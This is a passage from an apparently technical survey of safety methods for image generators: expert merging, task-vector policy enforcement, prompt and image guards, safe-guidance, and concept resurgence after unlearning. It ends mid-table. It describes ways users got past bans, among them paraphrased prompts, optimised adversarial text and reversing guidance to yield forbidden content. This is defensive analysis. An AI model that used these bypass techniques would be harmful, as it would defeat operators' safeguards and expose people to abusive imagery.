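4. Copy into the merged adapter the version that came first most often.

In symbols, neuron $j$ comes from expert

$$m(j)=\arg\max_i\ \sum_{k=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,i=\arg\max_{i'}\left|a_{i'}^{\,j}(p_k)\right|\,\right]$$

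where $a_i^{\,j}(p_k)$ is the output of expert $i$'s version of the neuron for prompt $p_k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the violence expert comes first on 50 prompts, the sexual-content expert on 30 and the hate expert on 20, the merged adapter takes the violence expert's version and nothing from the others.

Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with other ways of merging the same experts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured FID against real photographs here, so even the original model scores about 70.

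| Way of merging | Inappropriate pictures | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 51% | 33.5 | 69.8 |
| Adding | 25% | 4.8 | 179.6 |
| Averaging | 14% | 33.4 | 69.8 |
| TIES | 9% | 28.9 | 79.8 |
| Co-Merge | 7% | 32.3 | 71.0 |

Adding the experts together left the model unusable. Averaging them worked surprisingly well, probably because the experts overlap so much. Averaging preserves what they all learned, and it hardly changed ordinary pictures. An operator who could accept 14 per cent might reasonably prefer averaging. Co-Merge halves that figure but slightly lowers picture quality.

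It is less clear that Co-Merge works because different harms activate different neurons, as Liu and colleagues propose. With 10 prompts instead of 100, so one or two per category, 8 per cent of pictures were inappropriate and the CLIP score was slightly higher. An expert that produces larger numbers could be selected for most neurons whatever the prompt. Picking an expert for each neuron at random would be a useful control.

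Small differences between methods may also be noise. When Liu and colleagues retrained with 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the data, they got 10, 16 and 17 per cent inappropriate pictures, compared with 7 per cent using all of it. The rate rose as the data increased from 10 to 50 per cent, although they describe performance as declining with less data.

The full method gave similar results on three generators. I2P, the benchmark discussed in earlier sections, contains 4,703 risky prompts, and Unsafe Diffusion is another set of human-written prompts.

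| Model | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.5 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 35% | 55% | 35.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 17% | 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 47% | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 34.7 |

Training also reduced harmful pictures of concepts that weren't in the data. On 8,000 prompts about 200 new concepts, the share of inappropriate pictures from version 1.5 fell from 41 to 6 per cent. Xiang and colleagues tested the method independently on the same version and found 13.7 per cent harmful pictures on I2P and 16.7 per cent on Unsafe Diffusion, close to the original results. On a set of prompts written for video generators, 24.0 per cent of pictures were still harmful, down from 58.3 per cent.

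Liu and colleagues claim to remove seven times as many concepts as earlier methods, which managed about 100. But the tasks differ, because UCE had to make a model forget each artist on its list, while AlignGuard's model can still draw knives and only has to avoid harmful scenes with them. The older methods still couldn't do AlignGuard's task. When given all 723 concepts, UCE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions to 3.1, and ESD lowered it to 19.0.

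### Adding an eighth category

If the operator later wants to ban pictures that promote gambling, it needs a list of concepts, new pairs of pictures, and one more expert. Training an expert takes about two hours on one processor for Stable Diffusion and 18 for SDXL.

Then the operator has to merge the experts again. It must have kept the seven original experts, because the merged adapter no longer contains most of their neurons. It also needs harmful prompts from every old category. If it sampled only gambling prompts, the merge would probably assign neurons that the ban on violence depends on to the new expert. With 100 prompts and eight experts, the program has to generate 800 pictures, which takes about 40 minutes at the three seconds per picture that Lyu and colleagues measured.

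Adding the gambling expert takes little computing, but testing the result takes more work. Each neuron assigned to the new expert is taken from an older one. If the experts shared the neurons equally, each older expert's share would fall from a seventh to an eighth. Liu and colleagues merged all seven at once, so their results can't show how much an older ban weakens when another expert is added, and the operator would have to recheck all seven.

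An operator that decided to allow artistic nudity could leave out the sexual-content expert and merge the other six, but the model might still fail to draw it. The hate expert alone cut the share of inappropriate pictures for sexual prompts from 54 to 11 per cent.

An operator may also want different bans in different countries. Seven experts allow 127 combinations, and Co-Merge can produce any of them without further training, though each is a new model that needs testing. For language models, *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a network that generates an adapter for whichever subset of policies the operator chooses.

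For published models, Liu and colleagues recommend adding the merged adapter to the weights before release. This makes sense for a new generator, but it does little for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, because anyone could already download the originals when they released the aligned versions in early 2025.

### From 153 prompts to a policy language

Seven broad categories don't cover requests such as "stop putting this actor in advertisements". *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets an administrator write such requests as short policies, then changes the model's weights to match.

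To find out what people might want to restrict, the researchers first collected 153 problematic prompts from Reddit and I2P and compared them with the rules of six social media platforms and the laws of several countries. Two of the researchers labelled the prompts separately, then agreed on categories, and they stopped collecting when new prompts no longer broke any new rules. They identified 24 moderation needs, including bloody content, copyright infringement, falsified history, insults to religious beliefs and fraud. Because they chose the prompts themselves, the list shows what kinds of request exist but not how common each one is.

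The rules differed a good deal. Among the platforms, only YouTube explicitly banned weapon-related content. TikTok restricted harmful misinformation in general, but Facebook restricted it only in particular cases, such as when it might lead to violence. Accepted remedies also differed, and publishers in China can show a bloody picture if they change the blood to black or green.

A policy in Moderator names a method, the content and a reason:

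`REMOVE [obj: "Tom Hanks", act: "advertises McDonald"] BECAUSE "likeness infringement"`

The content can include an object, an action and a style. Context has no separate field and comes from the combination of these, so the policy above doesn't affect images of Hanks in other settings or the restaurant's other advertisements. The method can be to remove the content, replace it with something else, or cover it with a mosaic. The reason doesn't affect the weights, but it should help whoever has to decide a year later whether the ban is still needed.

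An earlier draft of Moderator's policy language had exceptions, as in "moderate visible organs in dead bodies unless in a medical setting". Wang and colleagues dropped them because mixing bans with permissions easily led to conflicts. This makes policies simpler but some real rules awkward to write. For example, Facebook bans uncovered female nipples except in contexts such as breastfeeding, health or protest. A Moderator administrator can't state that exception and would have to list the kinds of nudity to ban.

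### Subtracting what the model has learned

Moderator enforces a policy by first making a copy of the model worse. To ban pictures of naked adults, the program asks the original model for such pictures and fine-tunes a copy on them, so that the copy becomes better at producing them. The difference between the copy's weights $\theta_{\text{copy}}$ and the original weights $\theta_0$ is the task vector $v$. The program then moves the original model the opposite way:

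$$v=\theta_{\text{copy}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-s\,v$$

The strength $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues normally use 1. At that strength, if fine-tuning raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, the weight in the moderated model is 0.7.

The method assumes that if a step in one direction improves a skill, an equal step in the opposite direction harms it. The formula doesn't guarantee this or specify what the model should draw instead. For child sexual abuse material, another obstacle is that making the training pictures would itself be a crime in many countries. AlignGuard and any other method that trains on generated examples of the banned content have the same problem.

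Task vectors are attractive partly because they may depend less on a concept's exact name. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), which also applied them to Stable Diffusion, argues that methods such as ESD suppress a concept mainly for prompts close to the name used in training. Moderator still trains on prompts, so it first uses a language model to broaden each policy. A policy against "Disneyland figures" also produces prompts for Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck, along with descriptions that avoid the names.

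To replace Mickey Mouse with an ordinary mouse, for example, the program subtracts a task vector trained on Mickey Mouse prompts with pictures of Mickey, and adds one trained on the same prompts with pictures of an ordinary mouse. The paper's printed formula adds both vectors, but its text and diagram make clear that the first should be subtracted. A mosaic works the same way, except that the added vector is trained on pictures pixelated in the middle.

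### Banning the advertisement but not the actor

Subtracting the task vector for "Tom Hanks advertises McDonald" would also damage ordinary portraits of Hanks, because fine-tuning on the advertisement teaches the copy his face. Moderator therefore computes two more task vectors, one for Hanks ($v_A$) and one for advertising the restaurant ($v_B$), and adds them back:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+s\,(v_A+v_B-v_{AB})$$

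Here $v_{AB}$ is the task vector for the combination. Suppose the model had three weights, with

$$v_A=(0.3,\,0,\,0),\qquad v_B=(0,\,0.2,\,0),\qquad v_{AB}=(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$$

With $s=1$, the model changes by $(0,0,-0.1)$, which lowers only the weight specific to the combination and leaves the separate weights for the actor and the advertising unchanged.

This works only if the combination's vector contains something that the separate vectors lack. If $v_{AB}$ were $(0.3,0.2,0)$, the total change would be zero and the ban would have no effect. This is plausible because a generator can draw combinations it never saw in training, such as astronauts at a barbecue, from things it learned separately. Adding the separate vectors back can also overcompensate. If fine-tuning on the advertisement taught the copy less about Hanks's face than the portraits did, adding $v_A$ back would make the moderated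 model slightly better at drawing him.

Wang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the advertisement disappears but other pictures of Hanks remain. They also tested ten policies with 100 pictures each, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A language model rated harm from 0 to 10, and the average rating fell from above 7 to below 4. The model rated captions written by another program rather than the pictures themselves, so it could miss any detail the captions left out.

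### Several policies in one model

Each policy produces its own task vector, and the administrator will usually want to apply several at once. Wang and colleagues tried combining six largely unrelated policies, such as removing Tom Hanks, pixelating snakes and replacing realistic pictures with cartoons. Adding the vectors removed the banned content but also most other content. Averaging them kept unrelated pictures close to the original but left much of the banned content in place. Merging them with TIES suppressed the banned content and preserved the rest fairly well.

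Averaging was much less effective here than for AlignGuard, probably because a ban on snakes and a ban on an actor have little in common, so averaging leaves each with about a sixth of its strength. An operator may therefore be able to average many similar bans, but probably not a mixed list.

TIES doesn't remove all interference. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 6, 10 and 20 policies. The bans still worked, but scores for unrelated pictures fell as the number of policies grew. Some of this decline is expected, because Moderator keeps the largest 20 per cent of the changes in each task vector. If every policy picked its 20 per cent independently, 6 policies would change 74 per cent of the model's weights, 10 would change 89 per cent and 20 would change 99 per cent. Real policies overlap more than this, so the true shares are lower, but each added policy still changes some weights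 that earlier ones had not.

In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) also keep past task vectors and discard changes that conflict with the dominant direction, so that later removals don't undo earlier ones. They tested this on CLIP vision-language models, which match pictures with text, not on image generators.

Policies can also conflict in meaning. One of the six policies replaces fighting with kissing, while another test in the same paper replaces kissing with hugging. Wang and colleagues never put these two in the same model, but different administrators might. A prompt for a fight could then produce a kiss, because the policy against kissing is trained only on prompts that ask for kissing. Fixed anchors cause the same problem when the anchor later needs to be removed. Wang and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work.

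Moderator doesn't store its task vectors, because each is as large as the model. Enforcing a policy takes about 16 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 on SDXL, and an administrator who changes the list of policies has to recompute the vectors. Saving only the 20 per cent of weight changes that TIES keeps would take much less space and make it easier to withdraw a policy.

### What the user studies measured

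Fourteen people aged 23 to 26, recruited from universities, acted as administrators, and ten of them had moderated online communities. Each wrote policies for four set tasks, such as stopping the model from showing Einstein giving the middle finger, and could check each policy against 20 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. On average, a policy passed all the tests after 2.29 versions and 2.11 minutes of writing. Fine-tuning added 10 to 30 minutes after each version, so a working policy took about half an hour to an hour in total.

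This is good evidence that people with some relevant experience can learn the language quickly, but weaker evidence that their policies were sound, because passing 20 known prompts isn't hard. One participant's policy replaced Einstein with a bear and passed every test, but the model later turned out to draw other people as bears too. Participants were also told what content to ban and why, whereas a real administrator has to decide what a vague complaint should cover.

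In the other study, 32 people tried to get banned content from a moderated version of SDXL. Each had two tasks, with 15 attempts at each, and earned an extra dollar for succeeding. Wang and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for the banned content, such as cats instead of snakes and sweaty arms instead of bloody ones. Everyone could produce the target with the original model, but with the moderated one 65 per cent failed in all 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original. Those who succeeded mostly described the target in other words, such as asking for a "cute small tiger" to get a cat, or for water on the hand to get a sweaty hand.

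The ban makes casual misuse harder, which is all Wang and colleagues claim. But about a third of participants got past it with little practice and little to gain. A determined user can make more than 15 attempts, and others can copy any prompt that works. On the other hand, participants didn't know what the policy was, and a hosted service could block an account after several suspicious prompts. The models tested were also built for single tasks, so the study can't show how well a ban works when 20 policies are active in the same weights.

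## Safeguards around the generator that can be changed quickly

Even a short policy in Moderator takes 10 to 30 minutes of fine-tuning, and the operator then has to test the new weights. The operator of a hosted service can often act sooner by changing what happens to a request before, during and after generation.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose fake photographs of a mayor's arrest spread during an election, and the operator bans realistic pictures of identifiable people being arrested. A user then types "photo of our mayor being led away in handcuffs". The service can stop or alter this request at several points:

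| Layer | How the operator enters the rule | Extra work for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | Adds a phrase to a list | Comparing the prompt with every phrase |
| Language model that refuses or rewrites | Adds a sentence to its instructions | One run of the language model |
| Guidance during denoising | Adds words to a description of what to avoid | One more noise estimate at every step |
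| Image check | Edits the policy text given to a guard model | One run of the guard model |
| Account and regional limits | Changes a setting | Almost none |

Each change applies from the next request after the operator rolls it out. Testing the rule will usually take longer than entering it.

No single safeguard deals well with fake pictures of the mayor being arrested. If the operator adds "arrest" to the list of blocked words, the service also refuses illustrations for crime novels. A language model can apply the whole rule, or rewrite the prompt so that the picture shows a fictional politician. But a badly worded instruction to that model affects every user at once, which is one possible explanation for Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures. Guiding the generator away from handcuffs might still produce a misleading picture of the mayor walking beside two police officers. A check on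 the finished image works only if it recognises the mayor. A regional limit can confine the rule to one country, as X did with its bikini rule, though users can disguise where they are. Account limits help against people who keep trying.

### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes several of these layers in one large service. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model, the safety reasoning model, examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The card mentions neither guidance during generation nor regional limits. (OpenAI has since added a card for version 2.6 to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.)

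The safeguard layers change between releases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a service in which text classifiers screened prompts and image classifiers screened uploads. By September, OpenAI was using a language model to screen prompts and had added a check that analysed the prompt and upload together. A check that examines only one of them will make mistakes, because "Put her in a swimsuit" can be harmless for a drawing and abusive for a photograph of a neighbour.

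OpenAI tested the whole service with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With one of the two new generators, the service blocked 21.9 per cent of the prompts, 77.0 per cent led to safe pictures, and users would have seen an unsafe picture for the remaining 1.09 per cent. The figure for unsafe pictures was 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant.

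These averages combine categories with very different results. For hateful prompts, 87.7 per cent of attempts ended in a safe picture and the service blocked 11.9 per cent. For sexual prompts, only 10.4 per cent ended in a safe picture and the service blocked 89.1 per cent. Protection against sexual pictures therefore seems to depend heavily on the filters. It is unclear how many blocked prompts would have produced an unsafe picture, because OpenAI doesn't separate refusals before generation from blocks afterwards.

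Even a low failure rate matters because the service makes more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to an unaudited OpenAI figure reported by The Next Web. If one picture in a thousand came from a prompt as hostile as the test prompts, about 33,000 unsafe pictures would get through every week. OpenAI doesn't say how often the service wrongly refuses harmless requests, so outsiders can't judge how much the safeguards inconvenience ordinary users.

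OpenAI says it now judges its safeguards more by the harm a picture could do in practice and less by whether content matches a category. That could allow more pictures, but the card does not identify any rule that OpenAI has relaxed. The share of test prompts that the service blocked fell slightly, from 23.1 to 21.9 per cent, while the share of safe pictures rose. A better generator could explain these changes as easily as a looser policy could.

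Checks on prompts and finished pictures work with any kind of generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the replacement for DALL·E 3 as autoregressive rather than a diffusion model, which means that it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. OpenAI could still build on the safety measures it had developed for DALL·E. An adapter trained for DALL·E's weights would not have worked with the new model, and neither would any method that adjusts noise estimates, because an autoregressive generator doesn't make them.

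### Latent Guard: a list that matches meanings

Users can get round a list of forbidden words by using synonyms. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the list but compares prompts with it using vectors instead of spelling.

The generator's own text encoder turns the prompt and every banned concept into vectors. A small trained layer then applies cross-attention between them, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the words of the prompt. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the layer should give most weight to "murdered" and little to the other words. This produces a vector $h_{p,c}$, which describes prompt $p$ in relation to concept $c$. Another small layer turns the concept into a vector $h_c$. The service blocks the prompt if

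$$\min_{c\in C}\left(1-\frac{h_c\cdot h_{p,c}}{\lVert h_c\rVert\,\lVert h_{p,c}\rVert}\right)<\gamma$$

where $C$ is the list of banned concepts and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The expression in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. A higher threshold blocks more prompts.

The method trains on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, as in Sage, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Training moves "murder" closer to the first prompt and away from the second. When the harmful prompt used a synonym, the method ranked it above a harmless one 91 per cent of the time if it had been trained with the harmless partners, but only 61 per cent of the time without them.

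To add a ban, the operator computes one new vector and stores it. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 concepts and tested the method with a list of 145 others. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Banned word appears | Synonym appears | Adversarial text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
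| Language model without a list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard did at most one point better on the concepts it had trained on than on new ones, so entries added after training work almost as well. The adversarial text is a string that an attacker has optimised to give nearly the same text vector as the banned word. It gets past a word list but is much less effective against Latent Guard, which works from that vector.

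The method is also fast. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about 1 millisecond, and the slowest setup with up to 3,000 concepts took about 35. The 7-billion-parameter language model in the table took 383 milliseconds.

An error rate of 13 per cent is high for a busy service, though. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is harmful and the method is wrong equally often about harmful and harmless prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would catch 87 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly block about 1,300 harmless ones. The real number of wrongly blocked prompts should be lower, because the harmless test prompts were close copies of harmful ones and most ordinary prompts aren't. The operator can also lower $\gamma$ to block fewer harmless prompts, but the method would then miss more harmful ones.

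Latent Guard only detects concepts that are on its list or close to one that is. On a separate set of prompts, Unsafe Diffusion, it classified 79.4 per cent correctly with the full list of 578 concepts and 60.0 per cent with half the list.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a description

A harmless-looking prompt can also produce a picture that breaks the rules. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, compiled the I2P benchmark from real users' prompts. An automatic text rating classed only 1.5 per cent of them as toxic, yet 39 per cent of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them were inappropriate. In another test, the prompt "japanese body", which no sensible list would ban, gave nude pictures more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 35 per cent for 50 countries.

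Their method changes the denoising. Classifier-free guidance already computes a noise estimate for the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$, and one for no prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, $\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}$, for a text that lists what to avoid, such as "hate, harassment, violence" and so on. With $\alpha$ as the usual guidance strength, the program uses

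$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{none}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}}-\gamma)$$

$$\gamma=\mu\odot(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the safety correction (not Latent Guard's threshold), and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\mu$ decides where the correction applies:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\ |s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}})|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

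The developer chooses the scale $s$ and the threshold $\lambda$. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying explanation says that the factor can't exceed 1.)

For example, one entry might have an estimate of 0.2 without a prompt, 0.3 for the user's prompt and 0.4 for the unsafe text. With $\alpha=5$, ordinary guidance gives $0.2+5\times0.1=0.7$. At the "strong" setting, $s$ is 2,000 and the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.025. The prompt's estimate minus the unsafe text's estimate is −0.1, which is below the threshold, so $\mu$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.2. The result is $0.2+5\times(0.1-0.2)=-0.3$, which moves the entry away from the unsafe text. If the prompt's estimate were 0.5, the difference would be +0.1 and the program would make no correction.

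Schramowski and colleagues add two refinements. The program can skip the correction in the first few steps so that the picture's composition forms normally, and it can strengthen a correction that keeps the same direction from step to step. They tested four settings on version 1.4 with the I2P prompts. FID here compares the generated pictures with real photographs.

| Setting | Steps left alone | $\lambda$ | Inappropriate pictures | FID, ordinary captions |
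|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

Most of the remaining 9 per cent may be false alarms, since the detector's false alarm rate is about that high. The FID got worse at every setting, but Schramowski and colleagues argue that users slightly preferred the safer pictures. Their figure of about 63 per cent for image quality counts answers of "better or equal", so it shows that any loss of quality was small, but not that users preferred the safer pictures.

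An operator can add a rule by adding words to the unsafe text and loosen one by deleting words. But Xiang and colleagues found on version 1.5 that a long list can work much worse than a short one, so the operator should retest the old rules after adding a word. Using three noise estimates instead of two also increases the denoising network's computation by roughly half.

The method works only if the model still represents the concept it is being steered away from. If a developer has already redirected "nudity" to the empty prompt in the weights, the estimate for "nudity" equals $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$, so $\gamma$ is zero and guidance against that word does nothing. If the removal is incomplete and another phrase still produces nudity, the guidance won't suppress it. An operator who combines the two layers should therefore describe the banned content in several ways. Guidance can still complement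 an earlier safeguard, as when Schramowski and colleagues got better results by adding it to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

### Correcting attention during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion adjusts the network's output, whereas *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) adjusts what happens inside the network. Its experiments mainly use FLUX.1-dev, a newer transformer-based generator, loaded with a LoRA adapter made to produce unsafe pictures.

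Before deployment, they fit a simple classifier on labelled examples to find patterns in the attention maps that go with unsafe pictures. It gives each attention value a weight, collected in $W$. Then, at every denoising step, the program

1. runs the network and records its attention maps $\Phi$,
2. looks for corrected maps $\varphi$ that match fewer unsafe patterns, and
3. runs the network again with the corrected maps and uses that result.

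The corrected maps minimise

$$\lVert\varphi-\Phi_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\langle\varphi,W\rangle+\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\varphi\,\|\,\Phi)$$

The first term keeps them close to a safe reference, $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$, which comes from the base model. The second penalises unsafe patterns, and the third discourages large changes. The program takes five small optimisation steps and does not change the generator's weights.

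The table compares the method with UCE, ESD and a third removal method, MCE, on the same generator. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, judges the whole picture. The adversarial prompts come from a collection written to get past filters.

| Method | NudeNet, I2P | NudeNet, adversarial | Qwen-VL, I2P | Qwen-VL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe adapter alone | 56.3% | 81.5% | 8.1% | 60.0% |
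| UCE | 53.8% | 75.0% | 9.0% | 56.0% |
| ESD | 59.4% | 81.0% | 9.8% | 59.0% |
| MCE | 47.2% | 72.5% | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| Attention correction | 39.6% | 70.5% | 1.7% | 48.0% |

Attention correction did best in every column, and the CLIP score didn't get worse. But seven in ten pictures generated from adversarial prompts still showed nudity, which is too many for a service to rely on this method alone. On I2P, the two detectors gave very different rates, 39.6 and 1.7 per cent, so the true rate of unsafe pictures is uncertain.

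The strength setting is also confusing. In Azam and colleagues' formula, a ratio near 1 means a strong correction, but they label 0.25 "strong" and 0.5 "light", so an operator would have to recalibrate it.

This layer takes longer to update than a word list, because a new rule needs labelled examples and a new classifier. It also needs at least one extra run of the network at every step. The base model works as a reference here because the unsafe pictures come from the adapter, but it may be a poor reference for a new ban. If the base model itself generates pictures of fake arrests, staying close to its attention maps could preserve those pictures.

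### Guard models that take the policy as text

Older image classifiers have fixed categories and must be retrained to add a new one. Guard models such as Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the LlavaGuard family take a written policy along with the image, so in principle the operator can change the policy just by editing the text. But many of these models keep applying the policy they were trained on.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures that differ in one offending detail, such as a weapon that an editing program replaced with a camera. People labelled each picture under five policies, from one that allows everything in the test to one that bans even a kiss. The main score is F1, which is high only if a model flags most forbidden pictures and few permitted ones.

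| Model | Average score, five policies | Pictures passed when everything is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without guard training | 48.7 | 47.5% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 44.2 | 49.2% |
| QwenGuard-7B (LlavaGuard family) | 32.8 | 16.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 27.5 | 44.9% |

QwenGuard had scored 84.6 on the benchmark built around its own policy. The last column shows that loosening a rule may not loosen the guard, since QwenGuard still blocked five pictures out of six after the policy had allowed them all. That policy is extreme, and QwenGuard did better, at 66.0, under one closer to ordinary norms. Still, a general model without guard training had a higher average than all three guards. The best version of the guard that Piao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached 49.4, hardly more than the general model.

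Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, got further by training on the same picture under opposite policies. A picture of exposed nudity might be acceptable under a medical policy and forbidden under one for families. Let $s_{\text{ban}}$ be the guard's score for the answer "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the picture, and $s_{\text{allow}}$ its score under the policy that permits it. Part of the loss is

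$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\ m-(s_{\text{ban}}-s_{\text{allow}})\big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap until it reaches 1. A guard that only recognises nudity gives both policies the same score, so it can't reduce this loss. Without this loss term, the average F1 of the larger version fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

Song and colleagues kept 12 policies out of the training data. On these, they measured how often each guard was right, and also a paired score that gives credit only if the guard answers correctly under both the banning and the permitting policy:

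| Guard | Correct answers | Paired score | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.2% | 4.3 | 0.13 s |
| QwenGuard-7B | 49.9% | 9.1 | 0.21 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9% | 70.4 | 0.16 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 48.4 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.9 | 5.96 s |
| People | 90.0% | – | – |

The two older guards were no better than chance at following these rules, since guessing would get about half the answers right. PolicyShiftGuard is fast and changes its answer when the policy changes, but its accuracy was 16 points lower on new kinds of policy than on the kinds it had trained on, where it was right 86.3 per cent of the time. Gemini was more accurate on new policies but took 36 times as long. Song and colleagues chose pictures near the boundary of a policy, so error rates in ordinary traffic should be lower. Newer general models may also do better than those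 tested.

An operator that edits a guard's policy should therefore not assume that the edit has worked. It can run the guard on a few dozen pictures with both the old and the new wording, and check that the intended answers change and the others stay the same.

### Compared with changing the weights

Changing one of these safeguard layers doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. If a new rule turns out to be a mistake, the operator can delete it and the generator will draw exactly what it drew before.

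Adding checks increases false refusals. If three checks each wrongly refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they refuse almost 3 per cent. Extra checks should also catch more harmful requests. Three that each miss 10 per cent would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but in practice the misses overlap. A euphemism that gets past the prompt check may well get past the language model behind it. Adding an image check to a prompt check therefore helps more than adding a second prompt check, because the image check uses different evidence.

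Every layer also adds computing time for each picture, whereas a change to the weights adds none once training is over. At OpenAI's scale of 3 billion pictures a week, a guard that takes 0.16 seconds per picture would need about 133,000 processor-hours a week if it checked one picture at a time, which is close to the computing time for training the first Stable Diffusion.

Like the filter on the first Stable Diffusion, these layers don't protect a model whose weights are published. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a website offering Stable Diffusion, was generating pictures that the model's standard safety filter withholds. Safe Latent Diffusion can also be misused, because reversing the sign of its guidance steers the model towards the forbidden content.

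### A first response while the weights catch up

In the mayor's case, the operator could add the arrest rule to the language model's instructions and the guard model's policy on the first day, and limit it to the affected country. The rule will be crude, but the pictures are already spreading. Updating the weights takes much longer, because the operator has to collect matched examples, train the update and test it against every earlier ban. A rushed update could damage unrelated safeguards.

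The temporary rule can also help the developer prepare the permanent weight update. Blocked requests show how users phrase the forbidden picture, and appeals show which harmless requests the rule blocks by mistake, such as those for a film poster or a news illustration. After checking both kinds of request and removing personal data, the developer can train on some and keep the rest for the test set. It should run that test with the outer layers switched off, because the filters may otherwise hide a failed update.

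The operator can relax the temporary rule once the update has passed, but rules that depend on a user's country or on consent should stay in the service permanently. A ban that applies everywhere, such as that on child sexual abuse material, belongs in both the service and the model, because a filter can fail and a concept removed from the model can come back.

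## When a later update undoes an earlier one

An operator might remove a generator's ability to draw a celebrity in March, then train the same model on a customer's product photographs in June. The model may then draw her again, even though the second update had nothing to do with her. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. It can happen without an attack, because the new training pictures are harmless and whoever chose them may not know about the earlier removal.

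This forgetting is unusual because the model loses a restriction and regains an ability. A developer who checks only picture quality after the update will probably miss it, since being able to draw one more celebrity doesn't make the other pictures worse.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) report the same effect in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They removed objects, styles, celebrities or sexual content from models, then fine-tuned the models on ten concepts in sequence. Removed concepts came back even when the new training used general or unrelated prompts.

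### Ten other celebrities

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven methods for removing concepts to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained each edited model further. ESD and SDD fine-tune the model to respond to an unwanted prompt much as if there were no prompt. EraseDiff has a similar aim but a more complex training objective. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most to the concept and fine-tune those. UCE edits the weights directly, and MACE combines such an edit with LoRA training.

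The four tasks were removing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). The later training always used pictures of the same general kind as the removed content. After the celebrity removals, for example, the researchers trained the model for 1,000 steps on 25 pictures each of ten other celebrities. They trained a LoRA adapter in this stage, except after UCE, when they trained all the weights.

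The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which an automatic judge found the removed content, before and after the further training.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
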